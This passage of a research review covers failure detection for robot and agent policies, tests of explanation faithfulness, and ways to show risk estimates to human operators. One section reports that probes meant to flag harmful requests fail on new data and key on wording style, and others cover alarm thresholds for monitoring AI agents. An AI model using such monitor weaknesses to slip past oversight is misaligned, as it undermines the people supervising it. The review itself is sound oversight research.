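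Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, point out a weakness in how SAFE learns. It labels every step of a failed attempt as a failure, even if the robot did nothing wrong until the end. Their method needs only the outcome of each attempt, but it doesn't treat all the steps alike. It trains the highest score in a failed attempt to exceed the highest score in a successful one by a set margin:

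penalty = max(0, margin − highest score in failure + highest score in success)

With a margin of 0.5 and highest scores of 0.6 and 0.4, the penalty is 0.3. A second penalty pushes scores to be low before their sharpest rise and high afterwards. This improved balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on failures and accuracy on successes) by up to 11.7 percentage points over the best earlier detector of this kind. The operator can also tell from a sudden rise in the score roughly when the problem began.

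Failed attempts can be expensive or dangerous to collect. Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, detect failures without collecting them first by making small random changes to the policy's weights and measuring how much the resulting movements differ from one another. With five versions of π0.5, the AUROC was 0.961 on one set of tasks with rearranged objects, but only 0.640 on another. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) also needs no failed attempts, because it trains linear probes on demonstrations to estimate how much of its task the robot has completed, so a monitor can detect when progress stops.

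Other methods partly explain the score. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) predicts which of a fixed list of failure types is coming, to help choose a correction. *VLA-Scope* (2026) uses a weighted sum that separates the contribution of the robot's movements from that of its internal activations. An operator could see that the activations had raised the estimate, but not what those activations represented.

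Monitors that read activations can detect a problem before it is visible in the scene. But developers must refit them for each policy, according to *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026).

### Warning while the robot can still recover

A prediction of failure is of little use once the robot can no longer recover. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) measured how early their alarm went off relative to a point of no return. They saved the simulator's state at many moments in failed attempts by OpenVLA, then ran the policy four more times from each saved state. The point of no return is the first tested moment for which every new attempt failed, both from that moment and from all later tested moments.

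Their predictor is a weighted sum of sparse autoencoder features, averaged over the last 40 steps. The operator has to choose a threshold:

| Alarm threshold | Successful attempts with a false alarm | Failures caught before the point of no return | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

No threshold gives both early warning and few false alarms. The point of no return is also approximate, because if the policy's true chance of recovering from some moment were 25%, all four attempts would still fail about a third of the time.

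The features had an AUROC of 0.81 over all frames, compared with 0.80 for the raw activations. Before the point of no return, the features had an AUROC of 0.71. Some of this performance may come from identifying which task the robot is doing. The policy succeeded in 80% of attempts to put a book in a desk organiser but only 12% of attempts to put two moka pots on a stove. Based on the reported success rates for all ten tasks, a predictor given only the task would have an AUROC of about 0.70. The predictor takes its input from the network's first layer, averaged over the image, which may contain enough information about the objects in view to identify the task. Comparing attempts at the same task would show whether the features indicate how a particular attempt is going.

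The same problem affects the search for features that signal failure. For each feature, Rogers and colleagues looked at the 30 attempts in which it was most active. For four features, 29 of the 30 attempts failed. For three of these features, all 30 came from the moka-pot task, where about 26 failures would be expected anyway. The fourth, feature 480, is more convincing because its 30 attempts came from four tasks. When feature 480 is strongly active, the robot is often almost motionless near the object it should pick up.

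The researchers then had a vision-language model describe what happens on video as each feature becomes more active. They tested the descriptions by having a second model use them to predict the features' activity in new clips. The average AUROC was 0.76, compared with 0.58 when the descriptions were shuffled between features. For one failure feature it was 0.42, worse than guessing. Feature 480's meaning also varied, and on one task its description was of ordinary progress, with a robot moving a mug towards an open microwave. Rogers and colleagues treat individual descriptions as hypotheses, and the features as signs of failure rather than causes.

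### LM-X: training the policy to report on itself

All the monitors above read an existing policy. Lou, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *LM-X*, instead trained a policy to output three things along with each movement: an estimate of progress, a prediction of the motion that leads to the next important event (such as closing the gripper on an object), and the uncertainty of the movement. The training data included more than 20,000 hours of real robot activity, over 1,000 of them from failed attempts.

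For the progress estimate, each remaining step counts as −1 and a failure adds a large penalty. Ten steps before a success, the correct value is −10. If a failure costs 200 and the output is an average over possible outcomes, then −60 could mean that success is certain but 60 steps away. It could also mean that the attempt is 10 steps from the end and has a 25% chance of failing:

−10 + 0.25 × (−200) = −60

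The progress estimate is therefore not a probability of failure, as Lou and colleagues acknowledge. It is still useful when it changes unexpectedly. In one test, it fell as soon as the robot turned away from a yellow object it should have picked up. On seven real tasks, the average correlation between the estimate and actual progress was 0.91.

In the gripper example, the predicted motion could help show what went wrong. If it ends at the wrong place, the policy may have chosen the wrong target. If it ends at the bowl but the gripper goes elsewhere, the problem may lie in carrying out the plan. Lou and colleagues present these as hypotheses for an operator to check.

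The uncertainty output is learned from the policy's errors in training and estimates how much a movement could vary. It doesn't separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, so it may stay low when the robot encounters an unfamiliar object. A sudden rise in the output triggers a warning. With the threshold set to give false alarms in 10% of successful attempts, the warning came an average of 1.54 seconds before the failure began. MIND's alarms in simulation typically came after the failure began, but the two studies define the start of a failure differently. The average warning time also doesn't show how many failures went undetected.

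In a smaller experiment on five simulated tasks, training the policy to report on itself improved its performance. The policy succeeded 63.6% of the time with no additional outputs, 72.8% when the outputs were added only in the final stage of training, and 79.6% when they were included from the start. But this approach requires retraining the policy, which took about 20 days on 64 high-end processors for the full model. MIND, by contrast, can monitor a policy without changing it.

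In the version Lou and colleagues tested, only two of the three outputs affected the robot's movements, although they describe all three as part of the policy's control system and not an explanation added afterwards. The policy always uses the progress estimate to calculate movements. It used the event prediction in only three of the seven real-robot tasks, because it did better without it in the others. It did not use the uncertainty output to calculate movements. The researchers have yet to test whether changing one of these signals changes the robot's behavior in the way an operator would expect.

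## Testing whether an explanation is faithful to the estimate

An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it describes what actually produced the estimate. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) shows that a plausible explanation can be far from faithful. Many explanations of image classifiers are heat maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered most. When researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, the network could no longer recognise anything, but some methods still produced sensible-looking heat maps. Someone who saw only the heat map would have had no reason to doubt it.

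A test of an explanation is useful only if a bad explanation could fail it. But researchers still often judge explanations by looking at examples. *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) reports that about a third of some 300 papers proposing new explanation methods evaluated them anecdotally.

### Removing and restoring the named inputs

The deletion test is the easiest to run. It removes the inputs that an explanation ranks as most important, one after another, and records how fast the estimate changes. The insertion test starts from a blank input and restores the most important parts first, which should quickly bring back the original estimate if the explanation is faithful.

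Both tests need a comparison with random order, because removing almost anything eventually changes an estimate. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) applied the deletion test to classifiers of silicon-wafer images. A lower score means a faster change. One network's heat maps failed because they scored 0.544, slightly worse than the 0.508 for random pixels. Another network's heat maps passed, with a score of 0.221 compared with 0.480 for random pixels. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (2026) found that its explanations did clearly better than random order on both tests across 30 sales series.

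The two tests can give different results about which of two explanations is better. Suppose a robot's estimated risk of dropping a bowl is normally 0.1. Dim light alone raises it to 0.5. A transparent bowl or a shiny table has no effect alone, but together they raise it to 0.8. When all three conditions are present, the risk is 0.9. One explanation names the dim light and another names the transparent bowl.

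| Named cause | Risk with only this cause | Risk without it | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dim light | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 |
| Transparent bowl | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |

Sufficiency measures how much of the estimate is lost when only the named input remains, and it favours the dim light. Comprehensiveness measures how much is lost when the named input goes, and it favours the bowl. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that such reversals can occur between these two measures and a third, infidelity:

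infidelity = average of (change implied by the explanation − actual change)²

They conclude that the setting must justify the choice of measure. An operator who wants to know what to fix should use comprehensiveness, because replacing the bowl lowers the risk more than turning on a lamp does.

Deletion tests are less reliable for explanations of uncertainty. If a network is uncertain about a transparent bowl, covering the bowl with a grey patch may increase the uncertainty, because the network was not trained on grey patches. Schiller and colleagues describe this as a basic limitation of such tests. Their results on a table of wine data also show that a deletion score can reveal little about whether an explanation is repeatable. SHAP and LIME, two methods that rely on random sampling, ranked the inputs almost independently each time they ran. The correlation between runs was between 0.005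 and 0.128, where 1 would mean the same order every time. Yet their deletion scores were only about 5% to 9% worse than those of methods with nearly repeatable rankings. Comparing the rankings from two runs of the same method would have revealed the problem sooner.

### Randomising the model or the labels

The next test checks whether the explanation depends on the model at all. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) illustrates it with a model that has only two weights:

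output = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

A gradient explanation of this model consists of the weights themselves. With weights of 3 and −1, the explanation is (3, −1). If researchers replace the weights with random numbers, such as −0.5 and 2, the explanation becomes (−0.5, 2). A method that still gave (3, −1) could not be describing the new model. For a neural network, researchers randomise all the layers at once, one after another until all are random, or one at a time while the others stay as trained. They can also train a second network on shuffled labels, and its explanations should differ because it has learned something different.

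*Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls these checks necessary but not sufficient. An explanation can change with every weight and still be uninformative. Failures also need careful interpretation. Guided backpropagation, a way of making heat maps, is the best-known method to fail, but it passed in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), which used images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. The paper concludes that the result depends on the data. If an image contains a single object on a plain background, a heat map will almost always highlight that object, whatever the network has learned.

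Probes and sparse autoencoders need this check as well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found regions of its brain that seemed to respond to emotion. The paper reports a similar result for a language model with random weights, where a probe of the model's activations could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance. This is probably because even random weights pass on some information about which words are in the text, and the probe can learn that "excellent" suggests a positive review.

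The fair baseline for a probe is its accuracy on a copy of the same network with random weights, which may be well above chance. MIND's rule for naming features in a robot's network passed this kind of check.

### Comparing a probe with the text alone

A probe can also succeed on a trained network just by detecting words in the input. To check for this, researchers train a simple classifier directly on the text for the same task. The classifier often uses TF-IDF, which counts words and gives more weight to rare ones.

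*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) tested whether a model's activations improve predictions over the prompt alone. Activations improved accuracy in predicting whether an answer was right by at most about 3 percentage points over the best prompt-only classifier, which was within the noise. They improved accuracy in predicting whether the model would decline a question or invent an answer by 7.4 points over TF-IDF. The paper argues that declining is the model's own decision, so its activations must contain that information at some point. Whether an answer is right depends on the world, and the model may have no record of it.

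A stricter version compares right and wrong attempts at the same question, so the question's difficulty can't help identify the right one. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a TF-IDF classifier using the first 48 tokens of each attempt picked the right one in 76% of 237 pairs, compared with 71% for the probe.

Activations sometimes contain information that these simple classifiers miss. In *Why2Speak* (2026), probes were only slightly better than TF-IDF before a model reasoned about whether to intervene, but much better afterwards. In *Doomed from the Start* (2026), probes predicted which of an AI agent's attempts would fail, so an operator could stop them early. In one setting this saved 41.6%, compared with 9.9% for a monitor that used only the agent's visible behaviour.

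The text classifier must be a strong baseline. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) gave its classifiers the text that the model had processed so far, the same training examples as the probe, and a representation of 3,072 numbers, to bring the input closer in size to the activations. Even if the probe outperforms these classifiers, a better classifier might have matched it using the same text.

### Holding out whole types of problem

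A text classifier and a probe may both do well because the training examples share a giveaway. Testing on a type of problem that was completely absent from training can reveal this. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and then tested them on three new collections. These are the percentages each probe classified correctly:

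| Model | Same collections as in training | Dolly (all harmless) | HarmBench (all harmful) | AdvBench (all harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 100.0 | 79.2 | 16.5 | 21.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.5 | 86.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.6 | 84.0 | 30.5 | 43.4 |

When trained on a different set of harmful examples, the Gemma probe flagged 10% of the harmless Dolly requests and none of the harmful HarmBench requests. Lowering the threshold enough to catch some harmful requests would raise the false alarm rate above 10%.

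On familiar datasets, a classifier that just counted words and short phrases was usually more than 95% accurate, which suggested that the probes might also be using surface patterns. To test this, Wang and colleagues had a language model make harmful requests harmless without changing their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless versions, depending on the model and the data. When the researchers reworded these versions, the probes correctly classified 83% to 100% of them as harmless, which indicates that they had largely learned to recognise a style of instruction. The probes also reacted to single words, wrongly flagging 40% to 80% of innocent questions such as how to kill a Python process.

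These failures show that the probe could succeed on its training data without using information about harm. The activations may still contain that information, so more varied examples might produce a better probe. Meanwhile, an operator should avoid describing such a score as "the model recognised a harmful request".

### Intervening on the named cause

The tests on probes don't show whether the model uses the information, and the knowing-saying gap suggests that it sometimes doesn't. Researchers check this by intervening on the supposed cause, for example by steering.

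Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, distinguish three questions that need different evidence. For a feature named "gripper closing next", they would be:

1. Is the feature usually active before the gripper closes? Observation can answer this.
2. Does raising the feature make the gripper close more often? This requires an intervention, with random directions as a control.
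3. Would the gripper have stayed open this time if the feature had been inactive? This requires assumptions about what else would have stayed the same.

Operators investigating a failure usually want to answer the third question, but most studies address the first or second. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that readers could take roughly half to mean more than the evidence supported.

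Suppose that either of two features, A or B, is enough to close the gripper. Raising A closes it, so the intervention succeeds. But if both were active when the robot missed the bowl, switching off A would have changed nothing, so A would not be the whole cause of the failure. An intervention can also fail to reveal a real cause, because B can still close the gripper when researchers remove A. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes such backup routes as common in neural networks.

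A direction's label can be wrong even if steering along it has the expected effect. In *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), steering models along features for known concepts shifted each feature's own concept as expected, but also shifted unrelated ones. If steering along a direction labelled "gripper closing next" also lowers the arm, the direction may represent a whole grasping movement. A convincing test therefore measures both the behaviour that should change and the behaviour that should not.

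The direction may not be unique either. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, point out that if some direction has no effect on later layers, adding it to a steering direction doesn't change the output. Many directions can then have the same effect, so steering successfully with one doesn't show that it is the only one that works. Their experiments are weaker evidence than this argument. In one, two directions for positive sentiment pointed partly in opposite ways (a cosine of −0.54) but had nearly the same effect, which could mean either that both worked equally well or that neither did much.

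An intervention can also rule out a plausible explanation. In *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026), a probe could read a problem's difficulty from a model's activations. Steering along the probe's direction changed the probe's reading but not how long the model reasoned, so the direction did not control reasoning length, at least at the strength tested. Steering can also have an unintended effect, as when steering with MIND's features moved one robot arm the wrong way.

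### Rebuilding the predictions from the explanation

If an explanation describes how a model uses its inputs, it should be possible to predict the model's output from the explanation alone. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, turned this idea into a test of four methods for tables of data:

- Partial dependence (PDP) sets one variable to a given value in every case and averages the model's predictions.
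- Accumulated local effects (ALE) adds up the effects of small changes in the variable, which avoids unrealistic combinations of inputs.
- SHAP gives each variable a Shapley value for each prediction.
- LIME fits a weighted sum to the model's predictions for altered copies of one case.

PDP and ALE give a curve for each variable. For SHAP and LIME, the researchers made curves by averaging the contributions of cases with similar values. The rebuilt prediction is then

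average prediction + effect read from the first curve + effect read from the second curve + …

Suppose a model predicts an average skid of 4 metres. For one car, the wetness curve gives +2 and the tyre-wear curve gives −0.5. Adding these to the average gives a rebuilt prediction of 5.5 metres. If the model predicts 5.8, the explanation is off by 0.3 metres. The test fits only the overall average, so it has no flexible second model that could make up for a poor explanation.

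The score, R², is 1 if the rebuilt predictions match the model's exactly and 0 if they are no better than always giving the average. These are the results for 13 real datasets and four types of opaque model:

| Source of the curves | R² | R² with effects shuffled | R² with curves rescaled to fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | −0.416 | 0.823 |
| ALE | 0.713 | −0.741 | 0.806 |
| PDP | 0.702 | −0.654 | 0.805 |
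| LIME | 0.540 | −0.218 | 0.762 |
| The model's own predictions, averaged for each value of a variable | – | – | 0.781 |

SHAP scored highest and LIME lowest, while the difference between ALE and PDP could be due to chance. Rescaling LIME's effects raised its score by more than 0.2, so much of its problem was that the effects were too small. Shuffling each curve's effects assigned them to the wrong values of the variable. All the scores then fell below zero, which shows that the test responds to what the explanations contain.

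The last row is a control that uses no explanation method. The paper's introduction says the control scored below every method, but LIME's rescaled score is lower than the control's. The other three methods beat the control by only 0.02 to 0.04, and ALE's lead could be due to chance. Simple averages of a model's predictions therefore convey nearly as much about its general behaviour as these explanations do, once rescaled.

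The ranking also depends on the data. Selbæk and Hammer prove that if the input variables are independent, adding up the PDP curves gives the best possible summary of this form. On five artificial datasets with independent variables, SHAP was slightly worse than PDP. The real-data averages leave out a dataset on which PDP failed badly for one model.

The researchers then tested the rebuilt predictions against the actual outcomes. The opaque models had an average AUROC of 0.917, an additive model trained directly on the outcomes had 0.900, and the predictor built from SHAP had 0.895. The researchers argue that this favours using an opaque model with explanations, because it keeps the extra accuracy and the explanations are almost as informative as the additive model.

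The problem with that argument is that the opaque models' advantage of 0.017 comes mostly from combinations of variables, which these explanations leave out. When an opaque model and an additive one give different estimates for a patient, the explanation is likely to omit the cause of the difference. The additive model's curves, by contrast, are its whole calculation. Including terms for pairs of variables in this additive model might also have narrowed the gap.

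Selbæk and Hammer also tested six measures of explanation quality, including their own, by checking whether each rated an intact explanation higher than a damaged one. Their measure did so 97% of the time, and an older one, faithfulness correlation, did so 98%. Another measure, infidelity, rated shuffled explanations higher than intact ones in about two-thirds of cases. Two measures that reward explanations for concentrating on few variables rated the damaged version higher about two-thirds of the time overall. A short explanation may be easier to read, but being short doesn't show that it is right.

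An error during the project shows why the software needs testing too. For models with numerical outputs, the LIME program stores two copies of its weights, one with all the signs reversed. The researchers' code read the wrong copy, so every local explanation gave the effects in the wrong direction. An operator reading one would have concluded that worn tyres shorten a skid. A deletion test that ranks inputs by the size of their effects would have missed the error, because reversing the signs doesn't change the sizes. The researchers caught it and added an automatic check that runs LIME on a model whose output is known to rise with one variable and confirms that the variable's weight is positive. Anyone who uses an explanation program can run the same check in a few minutes.

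### When explanations disagree

Different methods often give different explanations of the same model. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) cites a 2022 study in which LIME, SHAP and gradient methods differed substantially, and practitioners had no reliable way to choose between them. Sometimes one method is wrong, but the methods may also measure different things, as sufficiency and comprehensiveness do. An operator should first find out what each number measures, and then test the explanations against the model.

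Two models can make the same predictions and still have different, faithful explanations. Suppose rainfall and road wetness always have the same value in the data. If one model estimates skid risk as 2 × rainfall and another as 2 × wetness, their estimates are identical. Explanations that attribute the first model's estimate only to rainfall and the second's only to wetness are both faithful, because each identifies the input its model uses.

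Models in a Rashomon set, a group of nearly equally accurate models, can make the same prediction but have different explanations. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) compared pairs of image classifiers that gave the same image the same label. Networks that differed only in their random starting weights often had markedly different heat maps. Including less accurate networks hardly changed the level of agreement, so picking only the best networks would not solve the problem. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* found that disagreement between explanations also depends on the type of model, even when the predictions match.

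*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* proposes that explanations should differ when models work differently and match when they work alike. A method that gave every accurate model the same explanation would look stable, but could be hiding differences in how they work. For an operator, this means that a faithful explanation describes only one model. If retraining that model changes the reasons but not the estimates, the reasons are poor evidence about what causes harm.

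### Warning signs

| Warning sign | Test that exposes the problem |
|---|---|
| The only evidence for an explanation is that it looks right | Remove the named inputs, and compare with removing inputs in random order |
| The explanation changes when the program runs again | Repeat it on the same case and compare the rankings |
| Heat maps highlight the same obvious shapes for every model | Randomise the weights or the training labels |
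| Harmful and harmless training examples differ in style or topic | Train a classifier on the text alone, and test the probe on reworded examples |
| All the test cases resemble the training cases | Hold out a whole type of problem |
| A feature is called a cause because it predicts the outcome | Steer with it, using random directions as a control |
| A feature is called *the* cause because steering works | Switch it off in cases where the outcome occurred, and check for side effects |
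| An effect has a surprising direction | Run the program on a simple model whose answer is known |
| Two methods name different inputs | Rebuild the model's predictions from each explanation |
| The reasons may be specific to one training run | Retrain the model and compare the explanations |

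## Presenting estimates and explanations to operators

An accurate estimate with a faithful explanation is useful only if it leads the operator to a better decision. The right display depends on what the operator can do and how much time they have. LM-X warned of a robot arm's failure about 1.5 seconds ahead on average, which might be long enough to press a stop button but not to read a decision tree. The explanation becomes useful afterwards, when the operator has to decide whether to restart the arm. Someone who approves an AI agent's payments may have a few minutes for each one. That is enough time to compare an invoice with the original order, so they can use an explanation that shows which line to check.

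When time is short, designers can settle the trade-off in advance. Let p be the estimated risk, and suppose that a missed danger costs k times as much as a needless stop. Stopping is worthwhile if

p × k > 1 − p, or p > 1/(k + 1)

Bhatt and colleagues give the example of a cancer diagnosis in which a missed cancer counts as 100 times worse than a false alarm. The threshold for raising an alarm would then be a cancer probability of 1/101, or about 1%. The operator needs to see only the alarm. But the rule requires calibrated estimates, and somebody has to say how bad each kind of mistake is.

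### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose an AI agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous. An alarm catches 90% of the dangerous actions and wrongly flags 5% of the rest:

correct alarms = 0.90 × 100 = 90
false alarms = 0.05 × 9,900 = 495
share of alarms that are correct = 90/585 ≈ 15%

More than five in six alarms are false, because there are 99 times as many safe actions as dangerous ones. An operator who knows only that the alarm catches 90% of dangerous actions may expect nearly every alarm to be real. If only 10 of the 10,000 actions were dangerous, less than 2% of alarms would be real. A test with many dangerous actions therefore overstates the share of alarms that will be real in ordinary use, where such actions are rarer.

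Raising the threshold makes each alarm more credible but misses more dangers. Say the higher threshold catches 70% of dangerous actions and flags 1% of safe ones:

| Threshold | Dangers caught | Dangers missed | False alarms | Alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% |
| Higher | 70 | 30 | 99 | 41% |

At two minutes per alarm, the operator would spend 19.5 hours on checks with the lower threshold and less than six hours with the higher one. The higher threshold avoids 396 false alarms but misses 20 more dangers, so it is better only if a missed danger is less harmful than about 20 false alarms. This assumes the operator checks every alarm with the same care. An operator who stops paying attention after a hundred false alarms might catch more dangers with the higher threshold.

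### Numbers, words, sets and colours

Percentages are precise, but many people find them hard to understand. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites some studies in which percentages improved people's performance and helped them decide when to trust a system, and others in which people found such estimates hard to interpret or act on. Bhatt and colleagues describe a survey of Germans and Americans in which 20% could not identify the biggest risk among 1%, 5% and 10%. People also tend to underestimate high probabilities and overestimate low ones.

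A frequency, such as "15 of every 100 alarms like this one are real", makes clear what is being counted. Bhatt and colleagues found no conclusive evidence that people understand frequencies better than percentages, and people seem to perceive a risk as higher when it is given as a frequency. They recommend using the same denominator throughout. In the survey, almost 30% of respondents could not pick the largest of 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000. They also advise stating both outcomes, because people react differently to an 80% chance of survival and a 20% chance of death. The alarm example would therefore add that the other 85 alarms are false.

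Words take less effort to read than numbers, but people interpret them differently. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very likely" for probabilities above 90%, while members of the public took it to mean about 60%. Small changes in wording can also matter. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites a study by Kim and colleagues in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to rely on a language model's wrong answers. The impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." had less effect.

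A prediction set lists the answers that a system can't rule out. In a randomised trial by Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, 2024), people were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets that had the same coverage guarantee. This suggests that the varying size of conformal sets is useful to people. It doesn't show that sets are better than probabilities, and *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that the best way for a person to use a set is not well defined. In the earlier robot example, the set leaves out "failure" whenever its probability is below 30%, so an operator who wants to stop the arm at a 10% risk could not tell from the set whether the risk was 2% or 25%.

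Coloured levels give more information than a single alarm and are quick to read. Using both thresholds from the example above:

| Level | Actions | Dangerous | Share dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 169 | 70 | 41% |
| Amber | 416 | 20 | 5% |
| No colour | 9,415 | 10 | 0.1% |

The operator could stop the agent on red and make a quick check on amber. But colours have the same weakness as words, because someone who has not seen the last column may think red means near-certain danger. The shares also have to be recalculated whenever the agent or its work changes.

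### Measuring appropriate reliance

An operator relies on a system appropriately by following it when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting correct advice. Asking people how much they trust the system doesn't measure either one, since they may trust it simply because it agrees with them.

Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured behaviour. In most of them, people made a decision, saw the AI's advice, and could then change their minds. Two common measures look only at cases in which the person and the system disagreed at first and one of them was right:

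relative AI reliance (RAIR) = switches to the system's right answer / cases where the person was wrong and the system right

relative self-reliance (RSR) = right answers kept / cases where the person was right and the system wrong

RAIR and RSR both range from 0 to 1, and higher is better. Suppose an operator is wrong and the system is right in 20 cases, and the operator is right and the system is wrong in another 10. If the operator switches to the system's answer in 10 of the 20 cases, RAIR is 0.5. If the operator keeps their own answer in 6 of the other 10, RSR is 0.6. With the advice, the operator has corrected ten mistakes and made four new ones, a net gain of six correct answers.

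If a more persuasive display raises RAIR to 0.9 and lowers RSR to 0.1, the advice corrects 18 mistakes and causes nine, so the net gain rises to nine. Accuracy improves, but the operator now lets nearly all of the system's errors through. That could do more harm than good if the operator is there to catch rare and serious errors.

RAIR and RSR exclude cases in which the operator and the system initially made the same mistake. They also require the operator to make a first decision without advice, but in practice the alarm often comes first. 20 of the 22 studies tested novices, so their results may not apply to trained operators.

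Raees and Papangelis list several changes that improved reliance in particular studies. These include second opinions and cognitive forcing, which makes people think before they accept advice, for example by having them commit to an answer first. Raees and Papangelis list showing the AI's uncertainty and giving explanations based on examples or input variables as having no effect.

### Experiments with uncertainty displays

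An earlier experiment found that showing uncertainty helped. Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023), in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, had 445 people judge 40 cases each, such as whether a student would pass a course. One group had no help, another saw an AI's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with a picture of its uncertainty. The prediction raised accuracy substantially. Adding the uncertainty display raised it further, by roughly a quarter as much judging from the test statistics, but this gain was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). People's confidence also matched their accuracy more closely.

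In a second experiment with 600 people, performance did not clearly differ between a single probability and a distribution, or between a needle on a dial and a plot of dots.

Two features of these experiments may have helped. The researchers had checked the uncertainty estimates against the correct answers, which can't be done for new cases in real use. Participants also found out after every decision whether they had been right, so they could learn when to take the estimates into account.

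Villavicencio and colleagues found no such gain. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from a language model. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw only the answers. The other three groups each saw an additional cue: one uncertainty score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the argument, or red shading on doubtful words. Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups, with no significant differences.

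The displays did change people's behavior. Red shading, which was meant to mark doubt, raised agreement with the model from 67% to 73%. With a score for each step, people opened a link on 32% of questions, down from 56%, and searched the web on 25%, down from 34%. The researchers suggest that these scores let people judge the answer without looking elsewhere. But the same model produced both the scores and the answers, and such scores are often overconfident, so people had replaced an independent check with a weaker one.

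A display can also lower people's confidence without making their decisions worse. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants were less confident when a forecast included its uncertainty. Their confidence had no significant relationship with how well they did the task, so the drop doesn't show that the display failed. Teams testing a display should measure the quality of decisions directly.

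### Experiments with explanations

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of an AI's explanation from the effect of its answer. They asked 27 students to find the missing panel in visual pattern puzzles. The students answered first on their own, then after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing an explanation of it.

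| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The explanations made students more confident but no more accurate. The experiment was small and could have missed a modest benefit. But in a larger experiment with 100 students, adding an explanation, a heat map or probabilities to the AI's answer also made no significant difference to accuracy, which was between 53.5% and 60.5% in the groups with AI help. The AI was right on 60% of these puzzles, so students could have done about as well by accepting all of its answers.

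Explanations helped a lot when the questions were in words. In a third experiment, 80 students answered logic questions from a law-school entrance test, again with an AI that was right 60% of the time.

| Support | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer and expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
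| Answer and AI's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The AI's explanations made students better at accepting right answers and correcting wrong ones. One likely reason is that readers can check a written argument directly against a written question, but have to translate a verbal account of a visual pattern back into shapes. However, the experiments also used different AI models, and the probabilities for the logic questions were often very high even when the answer was wrong, so Cohen and colleagues can't tell which difference mattered. Even with the best explanations, students failed to correct more than half of the AI's errors.

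Explaining the uncertainty itself has not yet been shown to have a similar benefit. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to check eight claims, each shown with an AI's verdict and its certainty as a percentage. One group also saw an explanation of the uncertainty, produced by Sun and colleagues' method for describing conflicts in the evidence. A second group saw an explanation of the verdict instead, and a third saw neither. The experiment is also a chapter of *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*.

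People used the AI's verdict 52% of the time with the uncertainty explanation, 58% with the verdict explanation and 54% with neither. These differences were not significant, and the type of explanation had no effect on confidence or trust. All three groups had the percentage, so the result shows only that adding an explanation to it made little difference. Some people found the uncertainty explanations contradictory and confusing.

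The percentage may have been confusing too. One display showed "False" with 31% certainty, which a reader could take to mean the claim was probably true. The figure was calculated from the entropy of the model's probabilities. If certainty is one minus the entropy in bits, 31% corresponds to a probability of about 81% that the claim is false. Displays should include an explanation of what their percentages measure.

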